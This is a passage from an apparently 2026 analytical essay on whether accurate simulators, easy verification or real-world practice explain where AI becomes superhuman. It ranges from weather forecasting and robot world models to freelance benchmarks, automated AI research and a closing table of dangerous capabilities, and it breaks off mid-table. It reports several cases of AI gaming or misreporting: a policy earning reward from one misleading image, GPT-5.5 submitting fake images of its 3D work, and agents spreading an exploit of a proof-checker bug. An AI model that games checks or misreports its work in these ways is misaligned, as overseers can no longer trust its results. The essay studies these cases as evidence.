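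The correction cut the share of records missed entirely from about two in five to about one in eight. Much of the physics model's trouble with record heat was therefore a consistent error that past measurements could reveal. But three days ahead, the corrected forecasts predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while the raw ones predicted about a third too few. On the combined score, the correction recovered only part of the AI ensembles' advantage.

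Messori and colleagues found that hybrid approaches, which use machine learning to correct physics forecasts or combine the two kinds of model, produce some of the largest and most consistent gains. Physics models can also help train AI models. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) suggests adding simulated extreme events to the training data to provide examples missing from the historical record.

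### Learning the simulator

An AI weather model is a simulator learned from data, but no agent acts inside it. A world model for agents predicts what will follow each action, so a policy can be trained in it instead of in reality.

DeepMind's MuZero, the classic example, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi in 2019 and slightly surpassed it at Go, although its search used a learned model in place of the rules. MuZero's network predicts only what the search needs, namely the reward, the likely moves and the expected result, and does not try to reproduce the whole board. This is close to the idea of value equivalence. But MuZero still played its training games in the real environment, which gave it an unlimited supply of exact data that a robot does not have, and every new batch of games exposed errors in its learned model.

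*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested what happens without that supply. The team took a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations, trained it further by reinforcement learning inside learned world models, and then measured it in a conventional simulator and on a real robot. The table shows the two world models that did best in the conventional simulator. The first two rows give success rates, and the last two give progress through the stages of a task.

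| World model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | Click a bell, conventional simulator | 44% | 75% |
| Ctrl-World | Adjust a bottle, conventional simulator | 55% | 71% |
| WoVR | Lift a bottle, real robot | 10% | 25% |
| Ctrl-World | Lift a bottle, real robot | 10% | 30% |

The skills carried over, but the real robot remained poor at the task. Policies trained directly in the conventional simulator still did better there than those trained in world models.

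A world model needs a way to judge success, which adds another source of error. In *PrimeSim*, a second network checks whether each generated image shows the robot's task completed. An attempt earns the reward if even one image passes, so a policy can earn it by producing a single misleading image.

Hand-written simulators remain strong competitors to learned world models. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), reinforcement learning in a conventional simulator raised a model's success rate on a set of handling tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%. The model also solved 39% of a group of longer tasks before practising on them, up from 0.4%. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) combined the two approaches by training a world model on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. With no real demonstrations, the policy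 succeeded in 35% of trials on a real robot arm. This is far from expert performance, but it beat the team's comparison policies trained on real demonstrations.

Learned environments work better for software. *Trace2World* (2026) rebuilt phone apps from records of people or programs using them, and trained an agent in the copies. In three comparisons on 100 tasks, the agent's success rate on real devices rose by 10 to 16 percentage points, or 55% to 94% of its gain in the copies. Training probably transfers well because an app has a limited number of screens and buttons, and the same tap usually has the same effect. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar apps, about 14 points, compared with 22 on the apps used in training.

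### Learning after deployment

A robot that keeps learning on the real task does not need a perfectly accurate simulator. HIL-SERL, a method from 2024, lets a robot practise on real equipment while a person steps in to correct it. In its developers' tests, robots mastered several precise handling tasks after one to two and a half hours of practice.

*WorldSample* (2026) adds a world model to this kind of real practice. On five real tasks, it raised the average success rate from HIL-SERL's 56% to 82% without more training time, and on the hardest task from 10% to 42%. A few hours of real experience can therefore be enough for some tasks but not for others, and a world model can raise the success rate a system reaches with those hours.

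Systems can also pass on what they have learned. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), AI agents that control robots learn skills from experience and store them in a library that other agents can use. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received the skills GPT-6 Astra had learned, its success rate on six easy tasks with a real robot rose from 13% to 70%. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

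### Where nobody has acted yet

Learning from real data seems to have a built-in limit, because a system that does better than any person will have to do things nobody has done, and there are no records of those. Jiang similarly warns in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* that a fixed set of data may cover too few kinds of action for a system to learn a strong policy. Even in weather forecasting, *WeatherNext 3* initially had strong biases in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. The developers reduced these biases by going back to the simulator, filling in values from the reanalysis and ECMWF's operational data where measurements were lacking.

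The objection is weaker for prediction than for action. Records of past hurricanes show where each storm went, even if every forecaster got it wrong at the time, so a system trained on them can learn to predict better than people. An unusual event in one place may also resemble events elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, which may be because the weather pattern behind it resembled past extremes in other regions.

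Records of human actions show only what people tried, so a library of human drone flights contains no examples of a drone flying faster than any person can. The team behind the racing drone Swift instead recorded real flights by a policy that could already fly fast in simulation. About a minute of this data was enough to correct the simulator, because it covered exactly the conditions of a race. The simulator only had to be good enough for the first attempts to be informative. The cycle can then repeat, with each improved policy collecting data a little further from what people have done. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that AI developers may overcome a general shortage of good training data by letting systems generate their own through interaction, both in simulation and in the real world.

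Whether an AI system can do better than its simulator by learning from real trials depends mostly on the cost, speed and safety of those trials. A robot that attempts a task once a minute can make 1,000 attempts in about 17 hours. The trial of the AI-designed drug rentosertib followed 71 patients for twelve weeks. A thousand such trials would need 71,000 patients and, run one after another, would take about 230 years. Safety can be as restrictive as time. A racing team may lose one drone in a practice crash, but a driverless-car company can't let its cars learn from collisions with pedestrians.

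Testing a weather forecast is cheap, safe and quick, because forecasters can compare it with the actual weather within days. But they can't choose which weather to test. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total on record, so even an exceptional season adds only a few examples of the storms that matter most.

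## Is it the simulator that matters, or something that goes with it?

Weather forecasting has plentiful records and quick feedback as well as a good simulator. Most fields where AI has done well have several advantages like these, so people may credit simulators for progress that came from something else.

At least six other factors could explain superhuman performance on a task. Its answers may be easy to check, as in Go, where the rules decide the winner. People may have left large records of their work for a system to learn from. The task may be fully digital, so a computer can attempt it thousands of times. It may be short, which leaves little time for errors to build up. Companies may have invested heavily in it. People may also be weak at it for physical reasons, such as slow reactions in drone racing.

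Several of these explanations can't be the whole story. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games, and Go doesn't require fast reflexes. Ataraxos surpassed humans at Stratego on a tiny fraction of its predecessor's budget. Companies also tend to invest where they already see progress, so investment is partly a result of the other advantages.

Cheap checking is harder to dismiss, as a few cases from games, science and robotics show.

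| Task | Accurate simulator? | Quick, reliable check? | AI compared with the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Far ahead |
| NetHack (2021) | Yes | Yes | Far behind |
| Protein structure | No | Yes, against measured shapes | Far ahead |
| Drone racing | Partly | Yes | About level |
| Packing and folding | No | Yes | Behind |
| Choosing drugs | No | No | Unknown |

Every domain where AI is far ahead of humans has a quick way to check results, but not all of them have an accurate simulator. A quick check was not enough for AI to get far ahead in NetHack, or in packing and folding.

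### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei proposes a law that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid.

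Wei lists five properties that make training easy: everyone agrees which answers are good, checking an answer takes a few seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the check closely tracks the answer's true quality, and it can rank many answers to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by guessing and checking. He expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

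A program that scores designs is a verifier in Wei's sense, and his fourth property is fidelity. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated picking the best of 4,096 candidates with a checker whose scores correlated 0.5 with the truth. The gain was 50.2% of what a perfect checker would achieve, as the selection formula predicts. So for a single design decision, the verifier's law and the simulator claim are almost the same claim.

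A simulator lets a system make attempts quickly as well as check the results, which matters when the system has to act step by step. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt, but the robot must fold it first, and that is slow on real equipment. Wei treats being able to check answers as equivalent to being able to build a training environment, which leaves out the time each attempt takes. He does say that digital progress has been faster than physical progress because the cycle of trying and learning is faster, but none of his five properties covers the speed of attempts.

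Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves few such benchmarks for comparison. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, similarly finds that reinforcement learning has mostly advanced in easily checked fields such as mathematics and programming. It lists creative writing, policy-making and healthcare as fields where good feedback is scarce and expensive.

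### Is checking always easier than doing?

Wei gives some exceptions himself. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection in 2022. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking gets hard when the checker has to handle any possible answer, especially when someone is trying to fool it.

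Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that there are many tasks where checking is not easier, but doubted that this matters much in practice. A checker can reject any answer that is too hard to judge and ask for a clearer one. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw someone has pointed out.

Christiano's response deals better with obscure answers than with wrong answers that look clear. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so it can have the same effect as an opponent searching for the checker's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that checkers that are easy to run, reliable and resistant to this pressure exist only in formal domains such as proofs, program execution and game rules. According to *Veritas* (2026), even benchmark checkers that experts have reviewed extensively contain flaws. Having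 an AI agent write the checker doesn't easily solve this, because the agent has no tests to run on the checker itself.

Whether a task is checkable can also depend on when the check happens. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, points out that a competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, but without one it is almost as hard to mark as to solve. Developers have the key during training, but a user with a new problem does not. A system can therefore learn from checkable problems and then work on ones that nobody can easily check. If the skill carries over, AI will do well on some tasks where the verifier's law would not predict success.

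When the checker is another AI model, its accuracy also depends on the subject. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models check answers more accurately on tasks that models solve more accurately. Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems were easier to check than to solve. On the other tasks, checking took essentially the same knowledge as solving, so a model that didn't know a fact couldn't reliably judge answers about it.

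### Freelance work without a simulator

No program can simulate how a client will react to an animation or a floor plan, so freelance work is a good test of how far AI gets without a simulator. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They include product designs, video games, architecture and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does.

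The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), which cited an update from the Center for AI Safety, a co-creator of the index. Better models, better set-ups and larger budgets all contributed to the increase. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other new models up to $50.

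This is very fast progress on work that has no simulator, which is some evidence against the view that fidelity decides how quickly AI advances. The performance is not superhuman, though, because the agent still fails on most projects and the comparison is with one paid professional.

One complication is that developers may have had practice environments for parts of this work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) report in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that startups build virtual workplaces where AI systems can train for office jobs, with an email inbox, a chat account, coding tools and a browser. These can copy the software exactly, but not the client.

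Second, the projects are fairly easy to check. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, about a sixtieth of the median time a professional needed to do the work, and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. The index therefore tests AI without a simulator only on work that is fairly easy to check.

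The projects that AI agents completed in 2025 fit the verifier's law less well. They were mostly creative, such as making sound effects for a game or designing logos, along with some writing and data visualisation. There is no objectively correct logo, but there are many to learn from, so the supply of human examples seems to explain these successes better than ease of checking does.

Agents failed partly because they couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development. To address this, the July set-up used a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety thought this helped turn extra spending into better work.

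AI models were still poor substitutes for the human evaluators. An automated grader overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model.

The index is also evidence against task length as a general explanation. Programming tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but the July results did not show this pattern for freelance projects.

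*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of the research organisation Epoch, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six models met the standard expected of employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One reason may be that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade. But the work also required models to gather context and use several tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of easy grading.

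### An exact simulator with little practice

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which the simulator is exact but AI still fails. The company gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, moving a chess piece to give checkmate, and loading a dishwasher. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room and layout.

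GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, the abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

The models practised and took the test in the same simulator, so there was no reality gap, and errors in the physics can't explain Astra's 39 failures. However, five attempts is almost no practice compared with the millions of steps robot policies usually train for. Like NetHack, the test shows that access to an exact simulator is not enough, but it doesn't show how well a model could do after training heavily in this one.

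Language models are also improving quickly on real robots. QbitAI (2026), another Chinese technology outlet, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF with 16 tasks for a two-armed robot and 30 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. The new model could unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

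*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot evaluation company Playground, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then improved sharply within three months.

A sudden improvement in contact physics probably didn't cause the gains, because they arrived with new general-purpose models. Simulators may still have contributed indirectly, since engineers often use them to train robot controllers. Anthropic found in earlier tests that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller.

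### Comparing many tasks at once

Individual cases can rule out simple explanations, but measuring how much each factor matters requires a comparison across many tasks. Two studies from 2026 come close to making one.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 22 fields, from formal subjects to law and history, and 55 systems in which AI improves itself by repeatedly checking its results. It graded each field by how hard answers are to verify on a benchmark of practical work. Fields where answers were harder to verify had fewer self-improving systems (rank correlation −0.75). Verification was hardest in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy. Models scored between 67.8 and 80.8 in these five, about as well as in fields where self-improvement has worked, so a lack of general ability did not seem to be the obstacle.

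This is the most direct evidence that checking matters, but it has weaknesses. The number of systems depends on where researchers chose to build them, and they may have chosen easily checked fields because success is easier to demonstrate there. The ability scores come from tests of recall, and models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work in every field, so two fields with similar recall scores may differ greatly in how well models do the job. The study also doesn't compare the effect of checking with that of a good simulator.

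Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model read descriptions of 17,951 tasks from 894 American occupations. It scored the 43.9% that need a physical body as zero and rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight traits, including how easily someone can verify the result, how easily a computer can simulate the setting, how long the chain of decisions is and how soon feedback arrives. Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76 out of 100.

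The traits mostly rose and fell together, and a single factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the ratings. If the tasks themselves follow this pattern, it will be hard to separate the effects of simulators and checking. The pattern may also partly come from the rater, since a model that rates a task as easy to train on might rate it highly on everything. Two other language models gave similar results, with correlations of about 0.97 across occupations, but they may share the same biases. The index also measures how trainable a task looks, not how much AI has improved at it.

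### What a fair test would need

A fair test would choose its tasks before anyone looked at AI's results on them, and would include tasks that are slow or difficult to grade. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with existing benchmarks. Raters who did not know the results would score each task separately for simulator accuracy, checking, human records, length, investment and physical demands. Where possible, they would base these scores on measurements, using the rank correlation with real outcomes for a simulator, and the cost and how often independent graders agree for a check. The test would then compare AI with the best human experts, at the start and again a year or two later, to see which scores predicted the gains.

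Separating the effects of these traits would take many tasks, because the traits overlap. If simulator accuracy and ease of checking had a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, it would take about five times as many tasks as if they were unrelated. The most useful tasks would be those on which the explanations disagree. For example, power plant operators and railway conductors score high on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index but low on older measures of how much AI overlaps with a job, because they work with little text. Musicians and chief executives score low on the index but high on the older measures. If AI improves faster at the work of operators and conductors than at that of musicians and executives, practice and checking probably matter more than the amount of text available.

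Researchers can separate the factors more cleanly by changing one at a time, as Chen and Han did with the accuracy of the training data for chip placement. To test the effect of checking, researchers could add errors to a proof checker or a set of software tests. To test the effect of practice, they could give the models in the humanoid test five, five hundred or five million attempts in the same simulator.

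## Would automating AI research remove the limit?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and monitor training runs for the companies that build them. If they took over all of AI research, they might invent learning methods that need far less practice, or write the missing simulators themselves. The shortage of good simulators would then delay superhuman performance only briefly. Sceptics expect that such systems would mainly improve on the tests available inside the company.

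### The case for rapid progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then the rest of AI research. It predicts that AI will be "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of the full automation of coding.

This forecast depends on a step that researchers at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, have studied and call a software intelligence explosion. In this step, AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the process into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

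This loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the effort each new improvement requires. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first, and lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If only labour mattered, research effort would also double, and each doubling of efficiency would take three quarters as long as the one before. But researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 1.41 times, and each doubling of efficiency takes 6% longer than the last.

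| What research effort depends on | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Labour and chips equally | 6 months | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If only labour mattered, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so something else would have to stop the process. 

Even if automated AI research keeps speeding itself up, it improves AI only at tasks researchers can measure. For AI to improve at every cognitive task, those gains have to extend to the rest.

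### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, rejects that last step. He thinks an isolated data centre would produce only the appearance of a singularity (runaway AI progress): scores would rise, but real ability outside the laboratory would not.

He starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He thinks today's models are good at what they have been able to practise, which is why a model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but still be far from able to work as a lawyer. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, each of which takes one engineer about a week and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model.

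Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data for this practice. The internet is full of writing about most jobs but has few records of people doing them step by step. Learning from such writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He says a more efficient learning method would not help with other jobs, because it would still have nothing to learn from.

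Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either. He argues that an AI system shut inside a data centre couldn't tell whether it was really improving, and he points to the finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passes automated tests. He also thinks some data can't exist in advance. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't simulate what customers will buy, because that only becomes clear when they choose. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central economic planning. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is useless within minutes of starting.

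He concludes that broad superhuman ability will have to wait until companies deploy AI throughout the economy and collect data on how it performs, though he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, the owners of data on real work have more power than they realise, and AI policy pays too much attention to what companies do with AI internally.

Reed himself calls the premise about missing data partly a guess and the argument about markets speculative. His board game is also a weaker example than it looks, because a computer can simulate its rules exactly and programs for poker and Diplomacy have already coped with human opponents. In Diplomacy, they did so with the help of existing records of human games.

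### Physical experiments and commercial platforms

*From AGI to ASI*, a report by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, is more optimistic than Reed about data. Wherever a good simulator exists, or AI coding assistants can write one, more computing power gives AI more practice. But even if AI proposed new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, it would still have to test them at the speed of real experiments. Faster computing does not speed up chemical reactions, and some systems, such as new organisms, are too complex to simulate accurately for long.

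The report also describes a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. According to the report, this model would be very unlikely to reach general relativity because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If AI systems can't form new concepts from raw observations, their progress may be limited to the pace of experimental science.

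More researchers would help with the thinking. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks, if it had the chips. The report leaves open how much each of these obstacles will matter.

Ding and Wang agree with Reed that AI needs feedback from the real world, but they think commercial platforms already produce plenty of it. They prefer this feedback to simulation for three reasons. A simulator generates only situations its designers anticipated. Its errors are found only in costly real trials. Its designers also have to write down a reward, which a system can learn to exploit, whereas a system on a trading platform can observe whether a payment cleared or a parcel arrived.

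Ding and Wang worry mainly that existing platforms are unreliable. An AI agent buying supplies might have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 26%. They want platforms to give agents stable rankings and a way to check every answer. If an agent can detect a failed step and retry it once, the success rate at 90% per step rises from 53% to 94%, but Ding and Wang argue that delays, costs and usage limits leave little room for retries.

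They estimate that the payments company Stripe alone processes between one and ten million checkable payments a day, while the largest curated collections of human preferences contain around 100,000 comparisons. But they concede that most payments provide little information beyond whether the money arrived.

Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which would benefit if AI developers came to depend on commercial platforms. They acknowledge that their proposals could concentrate the market in a few large platforms and make it harder for small sellers to be seen. They have proposed a test that would train the same model on real commercial data, on simulated data and on data it generates itself, but they have not run it. Until somebody does, their claim that real environments work better is a hypothesis about trade and similar tasks.

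### Why AI research is a special case

By Reed's argument, AI research should be one of the easiest fields to automate. The work is largely code, and he notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. A training run in a data centre is also a real experiment, so it avoids the reality gap that affects robots. Researchers can test whether a new method makes a small model learn faster by training that model directly.

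Researchers usually want to know how an idea will perform in a full-size model, but a full-size training run can occupy a large share of a company's chips for weeks or months. They therefore try most ideas on small models and hope that the results hold at full size. Davidson points out that some algorithms may work only at large scale. If so, the small run is a simulator of the large one with limited fidelity.

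Suppose the result of a small run has a correlation of 0.6 with the result at full size, and a company tries 1,000 ideas. By the selection formula, the best-scoring idea is on average 1.94 standard deviations better than a typical one. Using AI to produce ten times as many ideas of the same quality would raise this to 2.31, as would raising the correlation to about 0.71. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that AI might have better ideas than people, or for a company's ability to combine many small improvements.

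Researchers also use benchmarks as a proxy for usefulness. An automated research system will optimise harder for a benchmark than people do, and may find unintended ways to score well. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents refused to use it and tried to alert the organisers, so AI might also help catch this kind of cheating.

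### How much faster is AI research getting?

METR measures AI progress by each system's "time horizon", the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates this time for each task, then fits a curve for each system that predicts its chance of success from task length.

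Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

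These numbers are imprecise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since changed the tasks, so the 27-hour figure doesn't show whether her first forecast was too low.

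METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

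Reactions differed. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Davidson now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that an explosion will follow. A doubling of speed without a matching acceleration in computing power counts against the view that chips strictly limit research. Chips may still become the limit later, and he writes that it "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

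In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain that difference, since engineers can test serving code too. OpenAI's staff also chose which tasks to give the agents, so 46% is not the share of all such research that AI could do.

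Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index. The two may also refer to different things, since AI can help a company release models sooner without changing the long-run trend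 in their abilities.

Automating most of the coding can leave the overall pace of research almost unchanged. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% remains, so research goes at most about 1.7 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to check and correct the code.

### Can AI judge research?

Part of the remaining work is deciding what to try. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The newer models may therefore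 not be worse, but there is no sign that they are better.

The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much this gap matters. If quality and judgement are normally distributed, the model's 60% agreement with experts on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 with their view, and a person's 77% to about 0.75. Picking the best of 100 proposals would then gain 0.8 standard deviations with the model's judgement and 1.9 with a person's. The model would need to choose from about a billion proposals to do as well. The exact figures mean little, because the benchmark's pairs may not be random and the experts may be wrong, but generating more ideas is clearly a poor substitute for judging them well.

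METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability, which its staff scored and considered not useful in every case. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

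### Does skill carry over?

Reed's argument depends heavily on the claim that training in one area does little for others. He wrote in May 2026 that if training did carry over broadly, AI companies would have shown it by then. Since then, there has been some evidence against him: general-purpose language models now outrank specialised robot systems in Playground's tests, and they have improved quickly at freelance work. Neither result settles the question, because the companies may have trained their models on similar tasks.

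The results on judgement support Reed's view. Time horizons on checkable software tasks grew rapidly in 2026, but newer models did no better than older ones on TASTE. If skill transferred easily, we would expect models that can do a day's programming to have also become better at comparing two research proposals.

But a learning method can carry over to new tasks even when a trained model can't. AlphaZero's trained chess network could not play Go, yet the same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go. Automated researchers might likewise find a better method and apply it to existing data. AlphaFold applied a better method to protein structures that biologists had been collecting for decades, and AI weather models did the same with old weather records. Neither had to be deployed first. Reed is right that better methods can't help where there are no data, but fewer fields lack data than he suggests.

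Researchers disagree about how much the methods are improving. Reed cites researchers who attribute most gains in efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach the same performance to about a third each year. Better data can also reduce the computing needed, so both may be right.

### Learning after release

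An AI system might also be deployed knowing little about a job and learn it almost immediately. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a system without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because they can test how quickly a system learns on unfamiliar games, software and simulated robots, none of which has to resemble the eventual job closely. The tests only have to rank the learning methods correctly. Robots have already mastered some precise tasks within a few hours of real-world practice.

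Even a perfect learner needs enough evidence, though. Suppose a system is choosing between two approaches to a task, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. If the only feedback is success or failure, it needs about 80 trials of each to have a 90% chance of picking the better one. A robot that makes one attempt a minute would finish the 160 trials in under three hours, and 160 robots that shared their results would finish in a minute. A drug trial with a year of follow-up would take at least a year, however many patients it enrolled. A system learning to win presidential elections, one of Reed's examples, would get one result every four years.

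Wide deployment therefore gives a system more trials but can't shorten any single trial. Unlike Reed's isolated data centre, leading AI companies already sell their models to the public. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that regular use by millions or billions of people could produce good training data just beyond a model's current abilities. Waiting for deployment could delay progress by weeks in work such as customer service, where a company learns within minutes whether it has solved a problem, but could still delay it by years in medicine.

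## Which dangerous capabilities does the argument put first, and did they come first?

If AI masters tasks sooner where practice is fast and realistic, this should also hold for harmful tasks. Governments and AI companies could then predict which dangerous capabilities AI will gain first and test for those. The table rates five capabilities that worry security researchers, in the order the simulator argument predicts.

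| Capability | How well can a computer copy the environment? | Time for one trial | Can anyone score success reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Almost exactly, except for the people defending the network | Minutes to days | Yes, the attacker gets in or doesn't |
| Piloting armed drones | Flight well, jamming and enemy tactics poorly | Seconds in simulation, hours in the field | Mostly, though a wrong target can look like a success |
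| Chemical and biological design | Some properties of molecules, but not living organisms | Days to months | In a test tube yes, in people rarely |
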